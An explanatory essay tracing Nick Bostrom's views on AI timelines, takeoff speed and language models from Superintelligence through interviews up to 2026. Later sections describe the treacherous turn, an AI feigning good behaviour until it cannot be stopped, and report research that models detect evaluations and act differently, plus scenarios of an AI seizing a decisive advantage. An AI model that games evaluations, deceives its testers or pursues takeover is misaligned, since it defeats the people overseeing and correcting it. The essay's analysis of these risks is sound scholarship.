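# Nick Bostrom on language models, AI timelines and takeoff speed since 2019

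## What the 2014 book said about arrival dates and takeoff speed

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher with a background in physics, logic and computational neuroscience, and he writes mostly about humanity's long-run prospects. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he received a doctorate from the London School of Economics in 2000, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University from 2005 until it closed in April 2024, and then founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Before AI became his main public subject, he was known for the simulation argument, which concerns the chance that we are living in a computer simulation, and for the concept of existential risk, meaning a risk that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. He has given more than 1,000 media interviews, according to his press page, *Media resources and contact information*, so part of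 the record of his views is in interviews.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became a New York Times bestseller and supplied much of the vocabulary people still use to argue about advanced AI. In it, he considers what would follow if machines surpassed human beings in general intelligence. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which excludes a program that only plays chess. He separates the question of when machines will reach roughly human level (the timeline) from the question of how long the transition from there to superintelligence (the takeoff) will last. Someone can consistently believe that the takeoff is far off but will be fast once it begins. In 2014, Bostrom was unsure about the date but much more definite about the speed.

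### Arrival dates

In the book's preface, Bostrom says he is not arguing that a breakthrough is close. He writes that a big breakthrough in AI seems "somewhat likely" sometime this century, and that nobody can predict the date with any precision. His 2009 essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, was even vaguer. He wrote that human-level AI did not seem imminent and that it might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, with each possibility deserving some credence.

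For numbers the book turns to four polls from 2012 and 2013, which Bostrom wrote up with the philosopher Vincent Müller. The polls asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, which meant AI able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents were to assume that science would carry on without major disruption. These are the median answers:

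| Group polled | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
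| Combined | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

People who attend conferences on artificial general intelligence, who are presumably the most inclined to think it achievable, gave more than two fifths of the replies and strongly influenced the combined median of 2040. The other three groups all put the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI between 2048 and 2050. Bostrom warned that the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative, and concluded only that human-level AI had "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century.

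Bostrom thought the experts' median estimates put too little probability on late arrival dates. He wrote that a 10% chance of human-level AI still not existing in 2075, or even in 2100, seemed too low. This comment concerns only the tail of the distribution, and he gave no median of his own beside it, but it shows that he was less confident than the experts that human-level AI would arrive this century.

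The polls also covered how long superintelligence would take to follow human-level AI. Respondents in the combined sample gave a 10% chance that it would do so within two years and a 75% chance within thirty, while the most-cited authors gave 5% and 50%. In 2014 Bostrom thought a quick takeoff was more likely than the respondents did, though he was also more open than they were to human-level AI arriving late.

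### The routes, and what a language model is

Bostrom considered five ways of getting to superintelligence: artificial intelligence; whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a working copy of it on a computer; biological enhancement, chiefly by selecting among embryos; implants that connect brains to computers; and better networks and organizations of human minds. He thought AI would plausibly get there first, though he could not say how long it would take or how many obstacles remained. Emulation needed mainly incremental engineering and had some chance of being quickest. Even if emulation was ahead, he expected AI to overtake it near the end, because partial knowledge of the brain would give AI designers ideas to borrow. He thought embryo selection looked feasible but slow, implants looked unlikely, and better organizations would mostly help people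 work on the other routes.

The book came out before the large language model, the kind of system behind nearly all of today's general-purpose AI. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules. In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts those numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. Predicting so much text well requires knowing grammar and many facts, and having some ability to follow an argument. Developers then train the model further, using human ratings and problems with checkable answers, until it can hold a conversation, reason through a problem in steps and carry out tasks with software tools. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all began this way.

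In 2014 the closest available systems to today's language models were TextRunner, a University of Washington project that pulled simple facts out of 500 million web pages, and Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Bostrom discusses both as systems that extract information from text without understanding it as a person would. He also knew about deep learning, the method that language models rely on. An endnote says of neural networks, "Now they win contests," and offers them as a possible case of an idea that was set aside until fast graphics chips made it practical.

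### Three speeds of takeoff

Bostrom's takeoff starts when a machine matches the human baseline, the ability of one adult with the information sources and tools common in developed countries. This baseline stays fixed at its 2014 level. The takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly beyond the civilization baseline, which is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. These endpoints matter when comparing the book with later forecasts, because a forecast of the time from human level to "better than the best expert at everything" covers only part of Bostrom's takeoff.

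He sorted takeoffs by how long this stretch lasts.

- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Governments can negotiate treaties, researchers can try one approach after another, and most preparations made beforehand go out of date as better ones appear.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People can respond with institutions that already exist, but they have no time to design new ones or to solve hard problems of coordination.
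- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. Nobody need notice anything before the outcome is settled, and everything depends on what people set up in advance.

The boundaries between Bostrom's classes of takeoff speed are not exact. In the following chapter he counts a takeoff lasting weeks as "fast", though it would otherwise fall between two classes.

Near the beginning of Chapter 4, Bostrom writes, "If and when a takeoff occurs, it will likely be explosive." By the end of the chapter, he says more carefully that "a fast or medium takeoff looks more likely", while a slow one remains possible. His prediction therefore covers anything from minutes to several years. A two-year takeoff would fit it, so remembering the book as forecasting an overnight transformation leaves out part of the range.

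The Agricultural Revolution played out over centuries to millennia and the Industrial Revolution over decades to centuries. Bostrom acknowledges that, on this record, the base rate for a transition lasting days or months is zero. He remarks that such a transition lacks precedent "outside myth and religion", so his case has to rest on the mechanism.

### The formula and the crossover

He put the mechanism into one expression:

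Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, or how much work each gain takes. Bostrom admits that the expression is "merely qualitative" until somebody says how to measure intelligence and effort. It is useful because it splits a vague question into two that people can argue about separately. Progress speeds up if more effort goes in or if each gain takes less work, and he thought both would probably happen around human level.

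Bostrom considered the recalcitrance of an AI's algorithms, its content (what it knows) and its hardware. He found it hard to predict how difficult the algorithms would be to improve at human level. Content seemed easier to improve. He imagined a distant descendant of TextRunner that understood text as well as a ten-year-old child but read at machine speed. Within a few weeks it would absorb the Library of Congress, and it would then know more than any person and think much faster. Hardware might also be easy to improve if the first human-level system ran on a personal computer, because a million dollars would buy thousands of times more computing power. Scaling up would be far more expensive if the system already filled a supercomputer. He called a stock of unused resources, such as text or computing power, an overhang.

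The effort to improve the system comes from the system itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world. At first the system contributes almost nothing. As results begin to look promising, outside effort grows because more money and researchers arrive. The system may then reach the crossover, the point beyond which it does more to improve itself than everyone else does to improve it, written as O(system) > O(project) + O(world). According to an endnote, this may happen gradually, as the machine takes over one development task after another.

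A more capable system is mainly a better product until the crossover, after which it also does a larger share of the work of building the next version. Each gain then adds to the effort behind the next one. The book calls this strong recursive self-improvement, and it calls the rapid growth that may result an intelligence explosion.

### Two cases worked through

Let I be the system's intelligence, with I = 1 at the start. Suppose that the system alone supplies the effort and devotes all its intelligence to improving itself, so that optimization power equals I. Let k be a constant of one year.

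In the first case, recalcitrance stays fixed at k. The formula becomes dI/dt = I/k, and its solution is I = e^(t/k), which is exponential growth. Intelligence doubles every k × ln 2, or about 8.3 months if k is one year. It reaches 2.7 after one year and 7.4 after two, and a thousandfold gain takes just under seven years. That would be a moderate takeoff. If k is one day, the same gain takes about a week. Bostrom thought doubling times of seconds were possible in some scenarios, where growth happens at electronic speed and does not have to wait for new machines to be built.

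In the second case, the system gets easier to improve as it gets smarter, with recalcitrance falling as k/I, so dI/dt = I²/k. Dividing by I² and integrating gives 1 − 1/I = t/k, so I = 1/(1 − t/k). Intelligence reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months and 8 after ten and a half, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. It reaches 1,000 with less than nine hours of the year left, and at one year the formula diverges to infinity. No real system could reach infinity, but before that point the doubling time falls from months to minutes, which covers Bostrom's whole range of takeoff speeds.

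Bostrom works through a version of this second case in which outside effort continues. Suppose a constant outside effort c has been doubling the system's capability I every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of computing hardware and software combined. Because constant effort produced exponential growth, recalcitrance must have been falling as 1/I. At the crossover the system's own effort equals c, and from then on dI/dt = (c + I) × I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold gain arrives within 17.9. The time since the crossover is t = (1/c) × ln(2I/(c + I)), so capability grows without limit as t approaches (ln 2)/c, which is the old doubling time of 18 months. The earlier trend would have produced one doubling in that time.

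The formula can also produce slow growth. In a third case, which is not in the book, recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence and equals kI. The system still supplies all the effort, but dI/dt is now 1/k, so intelligence grows linearly and the thousandfold gain takes 999 years. The speed therefore depends on how recalcitrance behaves above human level, and very little can be concluded from the feedback loop alone. Bostrom concedes that the recalcitrance curve "is not yet well characterized". He offered his own two cases as illustrations, and claimed only that the loop tends strongly to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be.

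All these calculations depend on questionable assumptions. They treat intelligence as a single number and make a system's skill at AI research proportional to it. They also assume that recalcitrance follows one simple rule at every level of capability, with no delays for building chip factories or running slow experiments. Bostrom recognized some of these problems. He wrote that growth would take longer if it depended on physical construction, and that physical limits would end the runaway growth in any case.

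Readers criticized the argument for a relatively fast takeoff early on. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, called it one of the book's most controversial arguments and did not think it held. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a mostly admiring review, collects several objections. Grace had found surprisingly little evidence that putting more money into a technology reliably speeds it up, which weakens the inference from more optimization power to faster progress. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is only a name for being good at many mental tasks by means of many separate modules, so there is no single place to improve it and one project could not plausibly race ahead of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that exponentially growing complexity might limit machine intelligence,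 perhaps in the same way it limits human intelligence.

A reader's comment under *Superintelligence 6* has held up especially well. The commenter asked why a human-level machine that reads very fast would not have already read most of the internet while learning to read. The same goes for cheap hardware, which any sensible project would have bought earlier. Language models support the point about reading, since they acquire their abilities by reading the internet. Bostrom had said only that content recalcitrance would be low *if* the AI reached human level without having been able to digest such material. Language models don't meet that condition, so that particular overhang is largely used up before the takeoff begins. The objection does not affect the argument about the feedback loop.

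Another comment in that thread disputed the loop. The commenter granted that interest in a promising project will bring it more effort, but wrote that this is a long way from one project growing large enough to rival the whole world in producing the things it needs. The chapter doesn't estimate how far optimization power would grow or where the crossover lies. The objection seems right. The argument makes a fast takeoff plausible but doesn't show that it is likely, and Bostrom's claim that it is likely rests on a judgment about recalcitrance that he could not support with data in 2014.

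### Fast and discontinuous are different things

A fast takeoff is one that is over soon, while a discontinuity is a jump in capability well above the earlier trend. People often use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably, but either can happen without the other. The I²/k curve above shows a fast takeoff without a discontinuity, since it is smooth everywhere and follows one unchanging rule but still finishes within a year. A discontinuity could also be followed by a slow takeoff, if a new technique lifted AI overnight from well below human level to just about human level and the climb to superintelligence then took forty years.

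The book contains arguments for both fast continuous growth and a discontinuous jump, and does not always distinguish them. The growth that follows the crossover is fast but continuous. The book also suggests that a single missing insight might take an AI from below human level to far above it without passing through the levels between.

In some of the other examples, the jump depends partly on how observers perceive progress. Bostrom quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that the "village idiot" and Einstein are close together on the scale of intelligence, though people think of them as its opposite ends. An AI improving at a steady pace would seem dumb for years and then pass the entire human range in perhaps a month. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI contains a general reasoning module that improves quickly but goes unused because the specialized modules still give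 better answers. Overall performance stays flat until the general module overtakes them, and then improves at the pace the module had kept all along. The change would seem sudden to someone who had measured only the results and not the module.

The distinction matters because smooth progress is weak evidence against a fast takeoff. In Bostrom's worked case, capability doubles every 18 months up to the crossover, and the curve before that point looks like any other technology's. Steady progress does count against a discontinuity caused by a missing insight. Such a discontinuity could come without warning, whereas before a continuous takeoff, doubling times should shorten and machines should do a growing share of AI research.

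### From speed to a single winner

Bostrom cared about takeoff speed mostly because of its implications for power. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom counts a world democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI or even a strong set of self-enforcing global norms as possible singletons.

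How takeoff speed affects power depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leading project and the next. To estimate the gap, Bostrom looked at six Cold War technologies. The second superpower followed the first by about 49 months with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, four with satellites, one with human spaceflight, four with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. If AI projects are spaced like that, a takeoff of days would be over before the runner-up had begun its own, while a takeoff of decades would have several projects advancing at the same time. Either outcome is possible for a takeoff of intermediate length.

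A moderate takeoff can still produce a single winner. In the book's example, one project leads another by six months, and each needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the leader reaches the top and starts down the other side.

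The two equations above illustrate the same point when one project has a six-month lead over an identical rival. Under plain exponential growth with k at one year, the leader is always about 1.65 times as capable as the rival. Under the I²/k rule, the rival's capability has just reached 2 when the leader's reaches 1,000. A modest lead turns into domination only if growth keeps accelerating in this way, or if the leader uses the lead to hold the others back.

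An actor with the power to take over the world may not use it. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to establish a world government, although Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both favored launching or threatening a first strike. Bostrom says human organizations hold back because they dislike risking everything, they are unsure how a seizure of power would turn out, the conspirators fear one another, and conquest takes many lives and a lot of money. He argues that an AI might share none of these inhibitions. It might value additional resources without limit, a single unified agent has no fellow conspirators to fear, and a big enough technological lead would let it take over with few losses and at little expense.

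Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligence, meaning an outcome to expect without a special effort to prevent it. His argument draws on two claims about motives. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine's only goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. Such goals are also much easier to build in than human values. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same means, including self-preservation and acquiring more resources. If a machine of this sort had a decisive strategic advantage, people would be an obstacle to its goals or a supply of usable atoms. Bostrom acknowledged that this reasoning left some points unresolved.

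Testing an AI before its release might not reveal that it has bad goals. If it were intelligent enough to see that good behavior would get it released, it would behave well while it was weak and show its real aims only once nobody could stop it. Bostrom named this the treacherous turn. It is a danger at any takeoff speed, although a slow takeoff leaves time for somebody to catch an early, clumsy attempt at it.

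The rest of the argument depends much more on takeoff speed. It requires one system to get so far ahead that its goals alone decide the future, as would happen in a fast takeoff or a moderate one that accelerates. If the takeoff is slow and many projects go through it at the same time, it no longer follows directly that one badly designed machine would end humanity. The book covers such worlds in a separate chapter, where the concerns are falling wages, runaway growth in the population of digital minds, and the chance that a singleton forms later anyway.

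## What Bostrom has said about language models

In 2014 Bostrom thought AI was the most likely route to superintelligence, but he left open what kind of program would achieve it. OpenAI's GPT models later became a leading candidate. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020, the chatbot ChatGPT (built on GPT-3.5) in November 2022, and GPT-4 in March 2023. In November 2023, Florence Read interviewed Bostrom for the British website UnHerd and asked how close the world was to AI that humans could no longer control.

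### GPT-4 and the public debate

Bostrom told Read that public discussion of AI had changed radically in the previous six to twelve months. Before that, most people had regarded the subject as science fiction, and senior policymakers had not been concerned with it. Now Britain had hosted a global summit and the White House had issued an executive order. He thought technical progress was the main cause, because people "saw for themselves" how much the technology had improved from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The release of ChatGPT a year earlier fits this explanation.

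He was less certain about what the models would become. He saw no clear barrier that would necessarily keep systems from getting beyond human control within a year or two, though he did not call that the most likely outcome. Much depended on scaling, which means training a larger model of the same basic kind with more text and computing power. He said that scaling from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had "unlocked new abilities", but that nobody knew what the step to GPT-5 would do.

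OpenAI's own tests support the claim about new abilities. GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth. The tests don't show that scale alone was responsible, because OpenAI never published GPT-4's size and, after GPT-3, had also begun training its models on human ratings of their answers. Bostrom told Read only that nobody could rule out a large jump, not that a big enough GPT would be superintelligent.

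### Grokking

Bostrom brought up "grokking" to explain how a model might improve suddenly. The word comes from Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land* and means understanding something completely. In his account, an AI that finds a task too hard first memorizes more and more examples, which he called "the hard, sluggish way of learning to do something". Once it has enough neurons or has seen enough examples, it finds the underlying principle and its performance improves sharply.

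Power, Burda, Edwards and colleagues first described grokking in much smaller systems. In *Grokking* (2022), they trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT, on tables of arithmetic. One table covered division modulo 97, in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. They trained the network on half the table and tested it on the other half. It was nearly perfect on the training half within about 1,000 steps, but showed little sign of generalizing to the test half until about step 100,000. Its score on the test half then climbed, and was close to perfect after nearly a million steps.

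Nanda, Chan, Lieberum and colleagues worked out what such a network was doing in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their network learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible sums, and it used a form of clock arithmetic. It represented each number as a rotation around a circle and added two numbers by combining their rotations. For example, if the hand of a clock with 113 marks starts at zero and moves 100 marks, then 50 more, it points to 37.

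Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. The network computes the sines and cosines of wa and wb and combines them using trigonometric identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). It then gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. With a single k, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of k, because only the right answer scores well on all of them.

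The network had memorized its examples by about step 1,400. Over the next 8,000 steps it gradually built the clock method, but its test results stayed poor because the memorized answers interfered. Its test score jumped between roughly steps 9,400 and 14,000, as a standard training penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers.

The network behaved much like the general reasoning module in Bostrom's book. Its test score jumped suddenly, but the circuit that produced it had grown steadily. Grokking is therefore good evidence that gradual learning can produce sudden results, but poor evidence that the learning itself is discontinuous.

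### Whether large models grok

Bostrom's description only partly fits these experiments. He mentioned a model getting enough neurons or enough examples, but in each arithmetic run the network and its examples stayed the same and only the amount of training increased. Large language models also typically train on most of their text only once or a few times, whereas the small networks trained on the same few thousand sums repeatedly. His description to Read is closer to what researchers call emergent abilities, which are skills that larger models have and small ones lack.

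Some of that suddenness comes from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole number right about 0.1% of the time. At 80% accuracy per digit, it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90%, 35%, and at 99%, 90%. Steady improvement on each digit therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how close each answer came, the improvement with model size looked smooth.

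The all-or-nothing score is sometimes what matters, though, because a program that is 95% correct may not run. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and accurately forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text, but it found some individual abilities much harder to forecast. That difficulty supports Bostrom's remark that nobody knew what GPT-5 would be able to do.

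There is also some direct evidence of abrupt learning in language models. Olsson, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that models suddenly get better at using earlier text to predict later text at one point early in training. At the same point, they form circuits that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and continue it the same way. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), Li, Fan and Zhou looked for grokking itself in saved stages of a 7-billion-parameter model that had gone through its training text once. They also found a delay between memorizing and generalizing, but it occurred at different times for different groups of data.

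Bostrom was right that a large model can pick up a particular skill quickly after a long period of little progress. A jump in general intelligence would require many skills to appear at once, but Li, Fan and Zhou found that they appear at different times, which is evidence against such a jump. If a model learns thousands of skills abruptly but at different moments, its average ability can still rise smoothly.

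### Companions and surveillance

Bostrom also talked to Read about what people might do with language models well short of superintelligence. He expected automated persuasion bots, and social companions built from language models that might become "very compelling and addictive" once they had a visual form. He spoke at greater length about surveillance. Governments have been able to collect phone calls and social media posts for decades, but they needed an analyst to read any one person's messages closely. A language model could do that reading, estimate what every citizen thinks of the government, and write a different persuasive message for each. He thought a powerful regime that also fed facial recognition data and credit card records into the model might make itself immune to overthrow.

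This scenario requires only that people who already have power use an inexpensive machine that can read text without rest, something like the distant descendant of TextRunner that Bostrom imagined in 2014. It does not depend on the speed of a takeoff or on the machine having goals of its own.

He returned to companionship the following year in *The path to utopia*, an episode of the podcast *Clearer Thinking* (Greenberg, 2024). Greenberg said a friend of his still preferred to discuss her problems with him, but would choose an AI over some of her other friends. Bostrom replied that if AI becomes the better companion, people lose one way of being useful to each other. He also explained why he expected a general learner to automate most work. Programmers could in principle write separate software for every intellectual task in the economy, but he thought it would take far less work to create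 a single AI and let it learn them all.

### From answering questions to carrying out tasks

Bostrom told the host Hala Taha, in Young and Profiting's *Nick Bostrom* (2025), that "we possibly figured out a large component of the secret sauce" that lets the human brain learn almost anything. He said that large transformers show many of the same forms of generality as the brain, and that there is no reason to think they have hit a ceiling.

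He combined this with an older argument about hardware. An AI can fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull, and its transistors can switch billions of times a second, compared with perhaps 100 firings for a neuron. When he made similar comparisons in 2014, they showed only that machines could in principle far surpass people. If transformers also supply most of the learning method, there are fewer unknown steps between existing systems and superintelligence. But he qualified the claim with "possibly" and "a large component", so something important could still be missing, and he did not tell Taha what it might be.

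Bostrom also sorted current systems into three types from his book. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a task and then comes back for the next one. A sovereign pursues an open-ended, long-term objective, such as keeping the peace between two nations, and decides for itself what to do along the way. He said language models had in effect been oracles because "they don't really do anything but they answer questions". About a week before he spoke, OpenAI had released Codex, an agent that takes a programming assignment and works on the user's code, and he gave it as an example of a genie. He thought robots might carry out laundry tasks in the same way within a few years.

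These types describe the job people give a system, and Bostrom warned Taha that its inner workings could be quite different. He compared an oracle to a scientist asked whether a drug is safe, who has to make plans, win a grant and hire a team to answer. A question-answering AI might likewise develop internal processes that pursue goals, some of them long-term, perhaps without its developers intending it. A chat interface is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. A model that only produces text might still have learned to plan, and its developers would have to look inside it or watch its behavior in many situations to find out.

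### Human speech and alien goals

In 2014, Bostrom feared a machine whose only goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. He described much the same danger in *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews by Martin Ford, where he said he was concerned about an AI "very competently pursuing an objective that differs from what we really want", which would produce a future shaped by "alien criteria". Language models don't seem to fit this picture well, because they learn from human writing and talk much as people do. Any good one can explain why nobody would want the whole universe used to calculate pi.

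Bostrom told Taha in Young and Profiting that transformers and brains learn in similar ways, but he did not treat language models' fluency as a reason to expect human motives. He repeated the orthogonality thesis from his book. Some very capable people are kind and others are cruel, he said, and ability and morality can diverge even further in AIs because the space of possible minds is much larger than the space of human ones.

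Bostrom anticipated part of this objection in his 2014 book. He argued that an AI with the goal of making people happy might understand that its programmers did not want electrodes in everyone's brain and implant them anyway, because its goal was happiness, not what the programmers meant. A model that talks sensibly about human values has shown that it understands them, but it may still not care about them.

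Language models weaken one of Bostrom's reasons for expecting AI to have alien goals. He had argued that it is much easier to give a machine the goal of calculating digits of pi than to give it human values, which is persuasive if programmers have to define happiness or justice in code. But a language model picks up a workable grasp of such concepts from text, so developers can refer to them in ordinary words. They still have to make the model act on these concepts reliably, including when it is much more capable than its trainers. Bostrom described the problem in roughly this way to Read in 2023. He said that a method of steering AI would have to keep working at arbitrarily high levels of intelligence, when people could no longer understand what the system was doing, and that they might have to get it right on the first try.

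Bostrom did see current models starting to show one part of the 2014 picture, awareness of their own situation. He told Taha that until recently AI systems had not known enough about their circumstances to plan around them, and that for the most part they still did not, though he saw "glimmers" of this awareness. Developers train AIs partly in simulated environments, so a model that reasons about its position has good reason to suspect that it is in one. It might then behave differently under evaluation than in use. Bostrom compared this to Volkswagen, whose engineers designed cars to recognize an emissions test and pollute less during it.

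He returned to the subject in *Artificial Utopia*, a World Science Festival conversation with the physicist Brian Greene. According to the organizers' description, Bostrom shared research showing that leading models can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behavior. This meets one condition for the treacherous turn, the danger that a machine behaves well only until nobody can stop it. The other condition is a goal worth hiding. A model without such a goal might still behave better in a test because it has learned what tests reward.

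The human-likeness of language models also raises the question of how people should treat them. Bostrom told Read that the ability to suffer might be enough to give an AI moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. He thought an AI might qualify even without consciousness, if it had goals, conceived of itself as lasting through time and could form reciprocal relationships. He expected people to find this hard to accept, since they struggle to extend enough empathy to animals, which "have eyes and faces and can squeak". Language models have no faces, but they can describe feelings fluently because they were trained on so many descriptions of them, which makes their reports hard to use as evidence that they feel anything.

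### What Bostrom claims for the book

Discussing his 2014 predictions, Bostrom told Taha in *Young and Profiting* that it had seemed "quite predictable" that AI would eventually reach and surpass human level, and that he had concentrated on the risks because almost nobody in universities took them seriously. Later in 2025, he told the London Standard that he was "quite impressed by the speed of developments" and that the world appeared to be on track towards artificial general intelligence, as Al-Sibai reported in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* for the news site Futurism. Al-Sibai also wrote that Bostrom had been "mostly spitballing" when he wrote his 2014 book, but this paraphrase is looser than any of his quoted remarks.

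He made a stronger claim in Max Raskin's *Interview with Nick Bostrom*. The interview is undated, but Bostrom says he might watch the World Cup final "when that happens", which suggests the months before July 2026. Raskin asked whether he felt lucky that his subject had become so prominent. Bostrom answered that it would have been better if his warnings had proved false. He called the serious difficulties people now have in aligning AI, which means getting it to do what its developers intend, "an unfortunate vindication". He was talking about alignment and didn't credit the book with foreseeing language models.

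By then Bostrom was using Claude and other models in his work. He told Raskin that he asked them stray questions and used them as "a preliminary critic" to get questions and objections while an idea was forming. Later he used them to find relevant literature and proofread. Keeping up with AI had become a full-time job. When Raskin, who admires his writing, asked how he felt about AI making that talent less distinctive, Bostrom said, "I think all human skills will be surpassed."

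The book makes one prediction that can now be checked against language models. Its first chapter discusses the idea that some problems are "AI-complete", meaning that solving any one of them amounts to solving general intelligence. Bostrom thought understanding language was probably such a problem. Anyone who built a machine that understood language as well as an adult would, in all likelihood, already have one that could do everything else people can do, or be very close to it. In 2023, GPT-4 could summarize a contract or explain a joke, but it could not reliably carry out a long project on its own. Either it did not yet understand language as well as an adult, or understanding language was less close to general ability than Bostrom had supposed.

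## How Bostrom's timelines shortened

In 2014 Bostrom thought a big breakthrough in AI was "somewhat likely" sometime this century. By August 2026 he was writing on his homepage that the birth of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off". His timelines clearly shortened, but he seems never to have published a median, the year by which he would put the chance of arrival at 50%. The evidence for the change is his remarks to journalists and podcast hosts, some of them much weaker than headlines make them look.

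### The one dated probability

Bostrom's nearest thing to a numerical forecast predates his book. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he outlined "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century, or by 2033.

Bostrom estimated that hardware would need to perform between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second to match a human brain. If computers kept improving at the pace of Moore's law, they would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. For software, he hoped that programmers could copy the basic principles by which the brain learns. He offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about those principles in about fifteen years, or by 2012. He also argued that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI, because AIs would help to build better AIs.

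Computer hardware advanced when Bostrom had expected. In a postscript from October 2005, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, but that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. On software, he correctly expected success from networks that learn for themselves and need little hand-coding, which is a fair description of language models. But he was wrong to doubt that backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's numbers during training, would work well beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train networks with billions of adjustable numbers.

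In March 2008 he added another postscript to clear up a misunderstanding. He wrote that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and that someone could also outline a case against. All things considered, he gave "less than a 50% probability" to superintelligence by 2033.

This appears to be the only time Bostrom has publicly tied a probability of his own to a year, and he gave only an upper limit, which is consistent with a 45% chance or a 5% chance. It does show that in 2008 his median was later than 2033, or that he had no median because he doubted that superintelligence would ever arrive.

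Despite the postscript, people still treat 2033 as Bostrom's prediction, although he rated superintelligence by then as less likely than not. The website Boys Who Cried AI, an archive of dated forecasts, lists the 1998 paper with a predicted arrival of 2033 and marks the prediction "open".

### From "this century" to "some contraction"

In April 2019, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Bostrom compared AI with climate change in Business Insider's *AI is a greater threat to human existence than climate change* (2019). He did not expect climate change to cause the century's biggest upheaval, and presumably thought AI would. That is a little firmer than the "somewhat likely" in his book, but it allows any date up to 2100, and he was ranking dangers rather than forecasting.

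Bostrom left dates just as open in a talk for *Sommar i P1*, a Swedish radio series in which well-known people discuss their lives and choose the music. The talk is from roughly the same period. It mentions the 2017 Swedish edition of his book, and Karbing (2022), in *Nick Bostrom - Sommar i P1 Radio Show*, placed the broadcast "a few years ago" when she posted her English translation that June. He told listeners that technology would at some point fundamentally change humanity's prospects, but that the timing was uncertain. He thought AI with the capacities of a mouse or a cat might come in the near future, and he wanted to know what people would then owe it morally. At the end he said that "perhaps" humanity had to carry the baton only "a little" further before handing it to AI or to an upgraded version of itself. The line is poor evidence of a short timeline, because the wording is vague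 and he was closing the program by thanking earlier generations.

Bostrom first acknowledged that his timelines had shortened in *How can we be certain a machine isn't conscious?*, an interview The Spectator published on July 9, 2022. The interview followed Google engineer Blake Lemoine's release of transcripts in which the company's chatbot LaMDA claimed to be conscious. Bostrom said, "We have some contraction of the timelines for when things will be technologically possible." He added that a kind of technological phase transition was approaching.

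ChatGPT came out more than four months later, so Bostrom had shortened his timelines before most of the public had used a capable chatbot, and before the surge of concern that he described to UnHerd the following year. It is unclear from "some contraction" how far he had shortened them. The phrase could mean going from forty years to thirty-five, or from forty to ten. He was also talking about when things become possible, and a government or company can decide not to build something it could build.

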